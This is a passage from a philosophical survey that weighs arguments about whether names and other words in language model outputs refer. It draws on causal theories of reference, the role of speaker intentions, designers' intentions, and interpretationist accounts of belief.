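Koch defends a stronger conclusion in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). He argues that many of the words current models produce refer to the same things as our words do. Like Mandelkern and Linzen, he is concerned with semantic reference. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, since his conclusion would be easier to defend if they had some.

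Koch divides the causal theory into two parts. The first explains how a name initially gets its referent, when somebody points at a thing or describes it. A model that has only received text cannot point at anything, but it could introduce a name with a description, and its users might adopt the name. The second part explains how a name passes from one user to the next, which is what matters for a familiar name like "Barack Obama". The people who wrote the training text belong to chains of speakers that lead back to Obama. The question is whether training a model on their writing makes the model's output another link in those chains.

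Kripke holds that whoever receives a name must intend to use it with the same referent. If a model has no intentions, it cannot meet this condition. Koch therefore examines what the condition might require and when. The table lists his conclusions.

| Possible requirement | When a speaker first picks up a name | Each time the speaker uses it later |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker intends to keep the name's referent. | Plausible for people, though something else could do the same job | Too strong, because people mostly use names automatically |
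| The speaker does not intend to change the referent. | Too weak, because nothing yet ties the speaker's use to earlier ones | Enough |

The intention in the first row is only to use the name for the person others use it for. If the intention had to be about someone the speaker could already identify, a person who had merely overheard "Feynman" could not use the name to refer to him, which would defeat the purpose of the causal theory.

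Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal objected to Devitt's earlier version of this view. They argued that if the intention matters only at the start, a speaker could never give the name a new referent later. Koch answers that a speaker who later intends to use the name differently does change its referent. He claims only that a speaker with no such plan doesn't have to keep renewing the original intention.

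For a model, the borrowing takes place in the first stage of training, when developers have it predict human writing. Developers design models to apply words as people do in the training text, and Koch thinks this design ties the model's uses to earlier ones just as an intention would. Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a word's old reference because some, like the woman who names her hedgehog "Napoleon", give it a new one. A model cannot decide to do that, so it does not need the intention. Koch admits that this depends on how people currently build models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

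Koch also thinks that models' names refer on rival causal theories. On Evans's theory, what a name refers to depends on where the information associated with it comes from. Koch suggests that a model's counterpart to this information is its stored data about which words tend to surround the name, and those data come from people whose information came from the bearer. He takes the strategy from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), which recommends removing from theories of reference whatever is peculiar to human beings. His suggestion seems reasonable for the name "Obama", because people have written a great deal about Obama. It is less clear for a model that has received only the sentence Luke read, because the source of that information is arguably Gödel.

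Finally, Koch extends the argument to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain actual samples. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Paradigm terms also include "gold" and "tiger" and, in Koch's view, social terms such as "money". Speakers pass these words on much as they pass on names, so if training continues the history of "Obama", it should also continue the history of "gold".

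### Whether training can replace the intention

The argument depends on the purpose of Kripke's condition that a speaker intend to use a name as others do. If the condition is only meant to exclude people who change a name's referent, then anything else that prevents such changes will serve as well. But the intention might instead be what makes a new use part of the existing practice. In that case a system without the intention would not be taking part in the practice, however reliably its output matched that of people who were. Mallory has objected along these lines that a chatbot does not intentionally repeat the names in its training text.

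Small children's use of names suggests that the intention can be very simple. A two-year-old who learns "Grandma" does not think about reference or communities of speakers. She tends to use the name for the person her parents use it for, and to change her usage when they correct her. If her intention consists only of these tendencies, training gives a model something quite similar. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children, but they also mention that having an intention may require consciousness or goals of one's own, which a model may lack.

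Koch's claim that design keeps the referent constant faces another difficulty. Suppose the owner of the hedgehog tells a chatbot about her pet and asks what Napoleon should drink. If the chatbot replies "Napoleon should have water, not milk," the name refers to the hedgehog if it refers to anyone, although nearly every "Napoleon" in the training text refers to the general. Koch allows for this because he thinks a model can also inherit a name's reference from a user for the length of one conversation. But then the design ensures only that the model continues some existing use of the name, and something else must determine which use.

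A human speaker's intention usually determines which sense an ambiguous word has. A reviewer of Mandelkern and Linzen's paper asked about the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi," in which "kiwi" could mean the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we can tell the two senses apart in a model's output without mentioning intentions. The surrounding sentences usually make the topic clear. A model writing about the bird should also give higher probabilities to the names of other birds. In 2019, Andy Coenen and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model, represents an ambiguous word with different lists of numbers in different sentences, and that these lists cluster by sense.

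These are good ways of finding out which sense fits, but they may not be what gives the word that sense. When Luke writes about a kiwi, his other sentences help us discover which kind he means, but they don't determine it. A model's other sentences would have to both show which sense a word has and give it that sense, unless the model's internal representations can do one of these. This may be why *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects Mandelkern and Linzen's suggestion that the only intention a speaker could need is a general one to belong to a linguistic community.

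### Two questions about "water"

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies to Mandelkern and Linzen. He first points out that Kripke avoided causal language in describing how a name passes from one speaker to the next, and mentioned the receiver's intention instead. Ostertag uses "naive externalism" for the view that a word's history gives it a referent without the help of intentions or beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks they treat it as a promising way to argue that models' words refer.

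His objection relies on a theory of explanation in which every "why" question contains a contrast, stated or not. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in nobody else. Suppose John has paresis and José and Maryan do not. John had untreated syphilis and they didn't, which explains why he got paresis and they did not. It would not explain why John got paresis and another man with untreated syphilis didn't, because the two men don't differ in that respect.

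Ostertag then asks two questions about our word "water":

- Why does it refer to H2O and not to XYZ?
- Why does it refer to H2O and not to oxygen?

The history of the word "water" rules out XYZ as its referent, because there has never been any XYZ here for people to talk about. It does not rule out oxygen, because there was oxygen in the water whenever somebody pointed at some and called it "water". Any causal chain that leads back to H2O therefore leads back to oxygen as well. Names raise the same problem. Peano's face was also there when his parents named him, but "Peano" does not refer to his face.

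A naive externalist could appeal to experts, as Putnam did with the beeches, and say that "water" refers to H2O because we defer to chemists, who use the word in the presence of H2O. But oxygen is present then too. Ostertag tries limiting the claim to pure samples, since chemists don't call pure oxygen "water". However, they do call impure samples "water" when they ask for something to drink. If we count only their scientific remarks, we have to explain, without mentioning what anyone believes or intends, how ordinary speakers defer only to those remarks. Even scientific usage varies, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg has noted. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept almost any water, but one doing an isotope-sensitive study will not.

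The oxygen question is a real problem for naive externalism, but it concerns how "water" first got its referent, long before language models existed. Presumably people wanted a word for the liquid they drank and washed in, not for one of its ingredients. If their intentions explain why the word refers to H2O and not oxygen, Luke inherits that referent without having to fix it again, and a model might too. Koch's division of the causal theory suits this reply, because he needs models only to pass reference on.

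Ostertag would rightly say that the history a naive externalist appeals to does not include people's intentions. He would also ask whether the later links in the chain require intentions, the point on which Koch and Mallory disagree. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the relevant intentions, or if deference to other people's usage is not essential to reference, but he has doubts about both conditions.

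### An internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, begin by granting Mandelkern and Linzen's claim for a narrow class of words. They also give a reason to want it to be true. If a model writes a biography of Peano and "Peano" does not refer to anyone, then strictly only readers' interpretations of the biography can be right or wrong, not the biography itself. They withdraw most of this concession in the rest of their commentary.

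Baggio and Murphy first object that the histories of many words do not lead back to things in the world. They think that "democracy", "love" and "mathematics", which people have passed on for centuries, lead back to concepts in people's minds. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" are a clearer problem. "I" refers to a different writer in each training text, so its history cannot supply a referent when a model uses it. At most a model could inherit the rule that "I" refers to the speaker, and we would then have to decide who or what is speaking. This objection limits the argument from history, but it does not affect the argument's application to "Peano" and "gold".

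Baggio and Murphy also doubt that the pieces of text a model processes can have a history. These pieces, which engineers call "tokens" in a sense unrelated to Peirce's, can be parts of words. The software that prepared text for GPT-4, for example, divided "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This objection is weak, because the names in books still had referents when printers set them one letter at a time.

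Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is to externalism in general. Like Chomsky, they think a word gives instructions to systems in the mind and does not stand for an object. In one of their examples, John and James are chasing each other. We might say that John chased James athletically but not skillfully, and that James chased John skillfully but not athletically. Baggio and Murphy argue that no single event could have all these features, so the sentences cannot get their meaning by referring to one. But there may have been two chases, or the skill may have belonged to James and not to the event. The example seems no more decisive than Chomsky's about London.

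They are more persuasive when they borrow a distinction from Daniel Cohnitz and Jussi Haukioja. Even if reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind, the speaker's mental states may still determine *which* things. If I use "water" for whatever has the same chemistry as the liquid around here, chemistry matters to what I refer to. If I used it for any clear liquid that people can drink, my word would apply to XYZ as well. Similarly, the history of "Peano" may matter to what Luke refers to only because he is disposed to follow other people's use of the name. If a model has no such disposition, the name's history might contribute nothing to the reference of the model's word. Koch would presumably answer that training provides the disposition, but it is hard to say whether he would be right without knowing what the disposition has to be like.

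Like Strawson, Baggio and Murphy conclude that people refer, not words. In their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and the difference lies in the reader's mental states. But the difference must also lie partly in where the marks came from. Someone who took the trail for a message scratched by a child would be mistaken about the marks' origin, not about their own mind, and would admit the mistake on seeing the ants at work.

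Their compromise brings them closer to Mandelkern and Linzen than their conclusion suggests. They say that a model summarizing papers about electrons does not refer to electrons, but that its summary is *about* electrons and can contain true or false statements about them. Mandelkern and Linzen never claimed that the model refers. If the word "electron" helps make the summary true or false because of what electrons are like, then the word does much of what philosophers introduced semantic reference to explain.

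### Words without intentions

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees with Koch that names in a model's output refer, but thinks Koch's argument is needlessly controversial, especially its claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the training text. Models represent words as lists of numbers derived from statistics, and nobody has shown that people do anything similar. People also do things with words that a model trained only on text cannot, such as describing a beach ball they can see. Koch's argument also covers only names and paradigm terms, so it does not explain how "every", "not" or "might" could have their usual meanings in a model's output.

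Green also thinks that Koch overlooked implicit intentions when he considered what Kripke's condition requires. Koch denied that speakers have an explicit intention each time they use a name, and required only that they have no contrary intention. But most intentions are implicit, like those that guide us when we walk or eat. Suppose a woman said "Barack Obama" several times and then told us that she had not intended to refer to anyone. We would begin to doubt that she had been talking about the former president. Yet she would meet the condition that Koch accepts for later uses, because she had no intention to use the name in a new way.

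Green's own argument uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, in which a speaker utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, whether or not the speaker knows what they mean. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. The words would still mean that the dog is barking, and he would have said something true if it was. If settling dust happened to form the same letters, they would not be words, because grammar played no part in producing them. Since there is good evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that all their words have their ordinary meanings. If the training text uses "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, the name will be ambiguous in the model's output too. A sentence about the four causes will clearly be about the philosopher,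 but in other cases there may be no answer as to which man the name refers to.

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that Green misunderstood his claim about design. Koch meant that developers build models to continue existing ways of using names, not that models do so by the same mechanism as people. He also argues that it doesn't matter that a model cannot see a beach ball or make an apology. The causal theory does not require speakers to recognize the things they refer to, and a person who could not apologize could still use names.

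Koch then argues that phatic acts require intentions. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, which Koch takes to mean that the speaker intends them to belong to it. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not performed a phatic act. Koch also objects that sensitivity to grammar is not enough to connect a name with anybody. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and utters it in a grammatical sentence, he has not referred to anybody who happens to have that name.

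The objection about the made-up name is the better of the two. Green could reply that an invented sound is not yet a word of any language, so it has no ordinary meaning. But to explain why a model's "Peano" is the mathematician's name, and not a new sound that happens to match it, he would have to mention where the model got it. His account therefore seems to need the history he hoped to leave out.

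The objection about intentions causes trouble for Koch's own view. He holds that a model's design can replace the intention that Kripke required for borrowing a name. If so, it is not obvious why the design could not also replace the intention to utter words as words of English. Unlike a cough, a model's grammatical sentences are not accidental. To insist on intentions for phatic acts, Koch would have to explain why names can do without them.

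### If every premise is true

Suppose that training does continue the history of a name, and that no intention is necessary. Then the "Peano" in the model's sentence refers to Peano, and the sentence is false whether or not anybody reads it. The same goes for sentences about gold and tigers. Whether the model itself refers to anything is a further question. Koch has some sympathy for the view that a model always refers to whatever its words refer to, but he doesn't argue for it. If that view is wrong, models produce words that refer although no speaker is referring with them, which the bluntest form of the speaker view rules out. A defender of the speaker view would probably reject one of the two assumptions. They could still accept that models' sentences are true or false, since *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models' names belong to human chains of communication but holds that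 their output can have a truth value.

However, even a very simple program's words can get reference from history. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a word can refer derivatively if a suitable causal chain connects it to an original use. They apply this to a program that draws single words from a distribution based on human writing, ignoring the words before and after. On their view, "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare when this program produces it, but not when a program picking letters at random happens to spell it. So even if the argument from history succeeds, reference gained this way is not evidence that a large model understands its words.

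*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that the argument from history makes reference "too thin", because a word's history does not explain how its reference guides what a model does. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that has learned only from ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences, and that writes as accurately and fluently as one trained on Wikipedia. Suppose the two models are also identical inside. According to the argument from history, "Peano" refers to Peano in the Wikipedia model's output and to nobody in the other's, although this difference does not affect what either model does. An externalist can accept that result, since the people of Earth and Twin Earth also behaved alike while their words for water referred to different liquids.

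## Whether reference needs an intention that language models lack

The argument from history works only if a word can refer even though whatever produces it intends nothing. Many critics of language models deny this, and much of the debate goes back to a definition. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, take meaning to be a relation between linguistic forms, such as marks on a page, and the communicative intents that people use those forms to convey. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

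### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller work with two relations:

- *M* pairs each expression with the communicative intents it can evoke.
- *C* pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in a language such as English.

On Bender and Koller's account, a speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits what they want to communicate, and a listener understands it by using that meaning and the situation to work out the speaker's intent. The expression's relations to its conventional meaning and to the speaker's intent both connect linguistic form with something outside language, so they argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither relation.

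Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, though it knows no English, learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in his place. It copes with small talk, but when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot help. GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

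This prediction has not held up well, since today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. However, Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict strings, and many current models also receive images. The story was mainly about what the octopus *understands*, and it leaves open whether "coconut" in one of its messages would stand for coconuts. Bender and Koller say that the octopus's messages do not make sense themselves, but that the islander can make sense of them. Yet their relation *C* pairs English words with meanings and does not include the sender. Someone could therefore agree that the octopus understands nothing and still think that its words have their usual English meanings.

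### From "bat" to every word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject that combination. Their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* has two premises:

- An expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes.
- Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
- So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

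Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a person can talk about Aristotle without having met him, so their argument does not rely on models' lack of contact with the world. Their evidence for the first premise begins with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally suppose that she means the baseball bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she has said something false, because she was talking about an animal.

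This case counts against the idea that the surrounding circumstances could always pick out the sense of an ambiguous word, because here they point to the wrong one. It also resembles the case of Napoleon the general and Napoleon the hedgehog.

Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. But if they know that Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see that far, they will picture Sita. Either woman could also have borrowed the other's glasses, which makes four readings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can settle which reading the second sentence expresses. If a model produced these sentences without any intention, there would be no fact about which reading the second one expressed.

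So far the argument covers only words that need something extra on each occasion. To extend it to all words, Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from Lewis's point that the same marks belong to any number of possible languages, and add that conventions also vary between actual communities. If Sita says "There is something in the boot," she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would, or about the trunk of a car, as a British speaker might. Her intention determines which variety of English she is speaking, within limits. She could not use "boot" to mean the trunk in Toronto, because she could not reasonably expect anyone there to think of the car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that every meaningful use of a word requires attitudes that connect the speaker with one set of conventions rather than another.

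This step is the weakest part of the argument. "Boot" needs an intention because two actual communities use it differently and Sita could be speaking as a member of either. But nobody speaks the other languages that Lewis had in mind. English is an actual language because of a pattern of behavior and expectation among its speakers. That pattern depends on people's attitudes, but it doesn't follow that whoever produces a new occurrence of "photosynthesis" needs a further attitude to rule out languages that nobody has ever used. The ants' trail shows that marks must be connected with a community before they count as its words, but not that the connection has to be an intention.

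Indeterminacy is also not enough to show meaninglessness. Even if nothing settles which kind of bat a model's sentence is about, the word still doesn't mean teapots, and "A bat weighs less than a car" is true on both readings. It would be more natural to call such a sentence ambiguous than meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that they mean only that it does not express any single proposition. But then the examples of the bat and the glasses show that some of a model's sentences lack a definite content, not that "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" lacks one.

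### What models are supposed to lack

Whether the second premise holds depends on how demanding the necessary attitudes are. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton criticizes arguments that require Grice's intentions, in which the speaker intends the audience to recognize the speaker's intention. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" probably has no such intention. The meaning of "I now pronounce you husband and wife" also doesn't depend on what the official who says it privately thinks or intends.

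These examples do not affect Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, which requires much less: only implicit attitudes, which a speaker may be unable to put into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and each is connected with the word "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, that connection *is* her intention to talk about the animal. A child could satisfy this condition without knowing what a convention is.

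They give several reasons why models might fail even this test. The pieces of text that a model processes are often not units of meaning. Each piece has a fixed numerical code, so "bat" gets the same code whether the writer meant the animal or the club. They also say that because training rewards only correct predictions of the next piece, any implicit beliefs the model has are about which pieces tend to follow which.

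A language model represents the word "bat" the same way in every context only at the first stage of processing. Work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT suggests that, after that stage, the model represents a sentence about a bat differently when it follows a paragraph about caves than when it follows one about baseball. This doesn't prove that the model has two concepts, but it removes one of the main reasons for saying that it could not.

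Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that engineers can use the same kind of program to process images, proteins or brain scans. They conclude that nothing in the program registers whether its numbers encode English or the brain activity of a fish. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea answers arguments of this kind by noting that a careful account of firing neurons doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. The comparison shows that we can't rule out intentions by describing a system at a level where we wouldn't expect to find them, but it doesn't show that models have intentions.

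In their remaining argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a human speaker, Sita, with a language model. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. A model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and chooses partly at random, so it may give incompatible answers when asked the same question twice. They say that it also has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. This claim is less obvious than the others, because something in the model enables it to name the right station, and we would have to examine that before deciding how much it resembles a memory.

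### Deference and the word "and"

Mandelkern and Linzen thought that belonging to a linguistic community might be enough for reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Mandelkern and Linzen have not shown that belonging is possible without an intention. In their version of the Luke example, Lucy reads a web page about Peano and defers to its author because she uses the name "Peano" to express a concept she acquired from the page. If she later called her pet aardvark "Peano", explaining this new use would require a second concept. They think a language model has nothing comparable.

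They also consider Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information that the model received with the name. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of a model's information about the name is a famous boxer, the proposal implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a serious objection to the proposal as Cappelen and Dever state it, but not to Koch's view, which lets a model take a name's referent from the person it is talking to.

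One could also resist the argument by claiming that some words get their meaning from their role in reasoning rather than from anything outside the mind. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended models along these lines in 2022. "And" is the easiest example. Someone who accepts "*A* and *B*" may infer *A*, and someone who accepts both *A* and *B* may infer "*A* and *B*". A model that follows these rules might mean *and* by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false", without meaning anything. The structure amounts to conjunction only if the things it joins are already propositions. That seems right, but their reply then relies on their earlier conclusion that a model's sentences do not express propositions, so it gives that conclusion no independent support.

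### Pretending that a text means something

People learn a lot from models' outputs, which is puzzling if those outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by what they call *ersatz* meaning, which readers give to a text by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Readers take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. On this account, a reader who took it to mean a baseball bat would miss a chance to learn something but would not misunderstand the answer, because it has no meaning to understand.

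Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys, when they illustrate the word "tall" with an imagined five-year-old who is 130 centimeters tall. This is consistent with their view that the pretense often leads people to knowledge.

But the theory doesn't explain why the pretense works so well. If Sita reads an ant's trail as English and it happens to be true, she has been lucky, whereas a person who reads a chatbot's answers as English learns things day after day. That person would learn almost nothing by reading them as any of Lewis's other languages. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from sentences people wrote in English, many of them true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and still insist that it is not a theory of meaning. But it gives us much more reason to think the English reading is right than we have for any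 reading of the ant's trail.

### Meaning that comes from the language

Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, denies the first premise. She uses Kaplan's distinction between two ways an utterance or inscription might get its meaning. On the "subjectivist" view, its meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces it. On the "consumerist" view, its meaning comes from the language, whatever its producer thinks or intends. Pepp holds that human speech has meaning in both ways and that a model's output has meaning only in the second. In her view, people who call the meaning of a model's words an illusion mistake the subjectivist kind of meaning for the only kind.

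Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a system's words can have meaning even if the system fails the conditions for having thoughts about the world, because the meaning of words depends on a language that already exists.

Pepp's distinction describes the difference between Luke and a model well. Luke's text message gives us his opinion as well as a sentence about Peano, while the model may have supplied only the sentence. The distinction works less well for "bat", which has two meanings in English. If only the language contributes to meaning, a model's sentence containing "bat" would seem to stay ambiguous. That is a modest problem, much less serious than total meaninglessness.

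A harder question is what makes a model's output English. The consumerist view starts from the language that someone is using, and the ants were not using one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, citing Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), class her with philosophers who compare models to copying devices. If models are like copying devices, their output is English because it derives from people's earlier words. The comparison would also bring Pepp's view of models closer to her work on names, in which she held that an utterance refers to something in its own history and that conventions only help listeners find out what. Without some appeal to history, the two positions are hard to combine, because on the consumerist view the language determines meaning, and she had denied that conventions do this.

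### The designers' intentions

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler accepts that a text needs an intention behind it, but does not look for that intention in the model. He shares an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and their bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel" about buying a car. No employee has either man in mind when a message goes out, yet each "Samuel" refers to only one of them. One of the men once filled in a form, and the bank set up a program to write to its customers. Wheeler thinks the general, shared intentions behind these acts are enough for the name to refer.

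The example weakens Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument about Muhammad. Long before chatbots, banks used computers to send customers letters with their credit scores, and nobody supposed that the name on a letter referred to the most famous person with that name. A program with no concepts can use a name for the right customer if people have properly connected the name to that customer's record.

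Wheeler extends this to language models with Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, which is what a thing is supposed to do. His thermostat displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees. It has no intentions, but it displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so and it works. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers. If an accident produced a duplicate of the program that nobody had designed or trained, Wheeler thinks its sentences would be neither true nor false.

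He nonetheless rejects Koch's claim that models inherit names through chains of speakers. In training, he says, people's posts serve only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy, which doesn't require knowing what Kant was saying. His evidence includes ChatGPT's own description of how it works. When he asked why he should trust it, ChatGPT replied that it was repeating published accounts and not looking into itself. Those accounts may well be accurate about the training, but whether such training continues a chain of reference depends on what a chain requires.

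Designers' intentions can partly meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for something that selects English from all the languages the same marks could belong to. OpenAI's engineers clearly intended ChatGPT to answer English questions in English. But that intention is too general to settle whether Sita or Maya was wearing the glasses, and nothing corresponds to the bank's form. So Wheeler's account supports the view that most of a model's words have their ordinary meanings, but it handles hard cases no better than Pepp's does.

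### Libraries and photocopiers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have already said. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, so its words can have only *derivative* meaning. The word "Shakespeare" has basic meaning when a biographer writes it, and derivative meaning in a printed copy of the biography. It still refers to the poet on a copy made by accident, such as when the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier.

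Unlike a photocopier, a language model produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a simple program that randomly swaps the names in a sentence for others. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but intelligible because the program preserves the structure of the original. They suggest that a modern model does something similar on a larger scale. It takes its words from people's texts and combines them in a way that depends on how intelligible those texts were, so if it had been trained on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

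Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because a copier preserves what the author wrote. But they deny that language models respond to intelligibility. If the people who wrote the training data had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but entirely different meanings, the model would have had the same internal settings and outputs.

This argument would wrongly imply that our own photocopies are meaningless, because a photocopier in that community would have produced the same marks with that community's meanings. The better objection is that a copier reproduces a whole text, while a model recombines pieces of many, so nobody intended the new sentence as a whole. But most people think a sentence gets its meaning from its words and grammar, and Lederman and Mahowald can reply that a model takes both from people.

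### Names that a model coins

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty for the library comparison they have just defended. They asked ChatGPT, using GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If it does, the name cannot have got its referent from the training text, because nobody there had used "Marion Starlight" for him.

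In their second, hypothetical example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and uses those names to describe it. No earlier text could have supplied the reference, because the parts did not exist until the model drew them.

They consider four ways in which human intentions might supply it instead.

- People who rate a model's answers during training may give it human goals. But models without that training seem able to coin names as well.
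- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer, which is close to Wheeler's view. But if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's new names referred.
- The user may intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the story. But if a random process happened to generate the same request, the name would seem to refer just as well.
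- Readers may give the name its referent. But then it is hard to explain why a sentence that the wind has written in the sand does not count as meaningful when a reader understands it.

The argument about creators is not decisive, because it isn't clear that the display of a thermometer built as an ornament would state the temperature. The reply about readers is stronger. Lederman and Mahowald support it by imagining frogs that evolved a croak that sounds like "rain" and give it only on nights before rain. People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it still wouldn't be the English word.

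According to standard theories, whoever introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. So if all four sources fail, the model must have intentions for the new names to refer. Lederman and Mahowald take the new names as some evidence that it does.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined on the same day as he was, so the quoted description does not clearly exclude them. Readers think of Robespierre because he is the most famous of the three. If the model had selected him before it produced the name, that would be a reason to say the name refers to him. If it had merely continued a story about some French revolutionary, the name may refer to nobody in particular.

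The picture is a better example, but it has another explanation. Leverrier introduced "Neptune" with a description, and a model might similarly write that it will call the triangle on the left "Zib". If "triangle" and "left" have borrowed meanings, the description may pick out the triangle without any intention in the model. Lederman and Mahowald accept that such a theory is possible, but point out that somebody would have to explain how a name can begin without an intention to introduce it. They also have some sympathy for the compromise that models' old words refer but their newly coined names do not.

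### Intentions as the best explanation

The claim that a language model has intentions is more plausible on some theories of mind than on others. Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances, and are easy for people to derive.

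An apple's "desire" to reach the ground fails the second test, because we can tell when the apple has it only by watching it fall. A woman's desire for coffee passes all three tests. It helps us predict that she will go to the café, stop after a few cups and probably go back tomorrow. Nobody could work this out from the physics of her atoms.

Lederman and Mahowald apply the same standards to models. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of these answers in terms of training data and internal settings would be accurate but unusable. We can predict most of the same answers at once by saying that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. This can work even when the model invents a fact. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that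 it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, explaining its answers by its beliefs would fail, and interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs about Lu.

Interpretationism does not require a system to be conscious, and Lederman and Mahowald doubt that language models are. It does not require any particular internal arrangement either. It also gives a simple answer about "bat". If a model that has mentioned a bat goes on to describe its wings and diet, the best explanation is that it meant the animal.

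Philosophers who think that intentions depend on what goes on inside a system will not accept this answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are among them, since they explain Sita's intention by the concept that caused her to speak. Even an interpretationist has to ask which intention best explains the behavior. The text about "Marion Starlight" might fit an intention to refer to Robespierre, but it might equally fit an intention to give the user a good riddle. To decide, we could ask many more questions and see whether the answers still fit only Robespierre.

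### Disagreements about models and about reference

Leighton says that these disputes depend less on the facts about models than on rival theories of meaning. One way to check this is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they knew everything about how a model works and behaves.

| Disputed claim | Would they still disagree? | What the dispute concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A word can refer although whatever produces it has no intentions. | Yes. The same question arises for bank letters and photocopies. | Reference |
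| The intentions of a system's designers can give its words their referents. | Yes. It also arises for thermostats. | Reference |
| Training on people's texts continues the history of their words. | Probably, since they could agree about the training and differ about what a history requires. | Reference |
| A system has intentions if they explain its behavior well. | Yes. | The nature of intention |
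| A model distinguishes the two kinds of bat internally, and the difference affects what it writes next. | No. | Models |
| A model had settled on Robespierre when it coined "Marion Starlight". | Not much, once they agreed on what counts as settling. | Mostly models |

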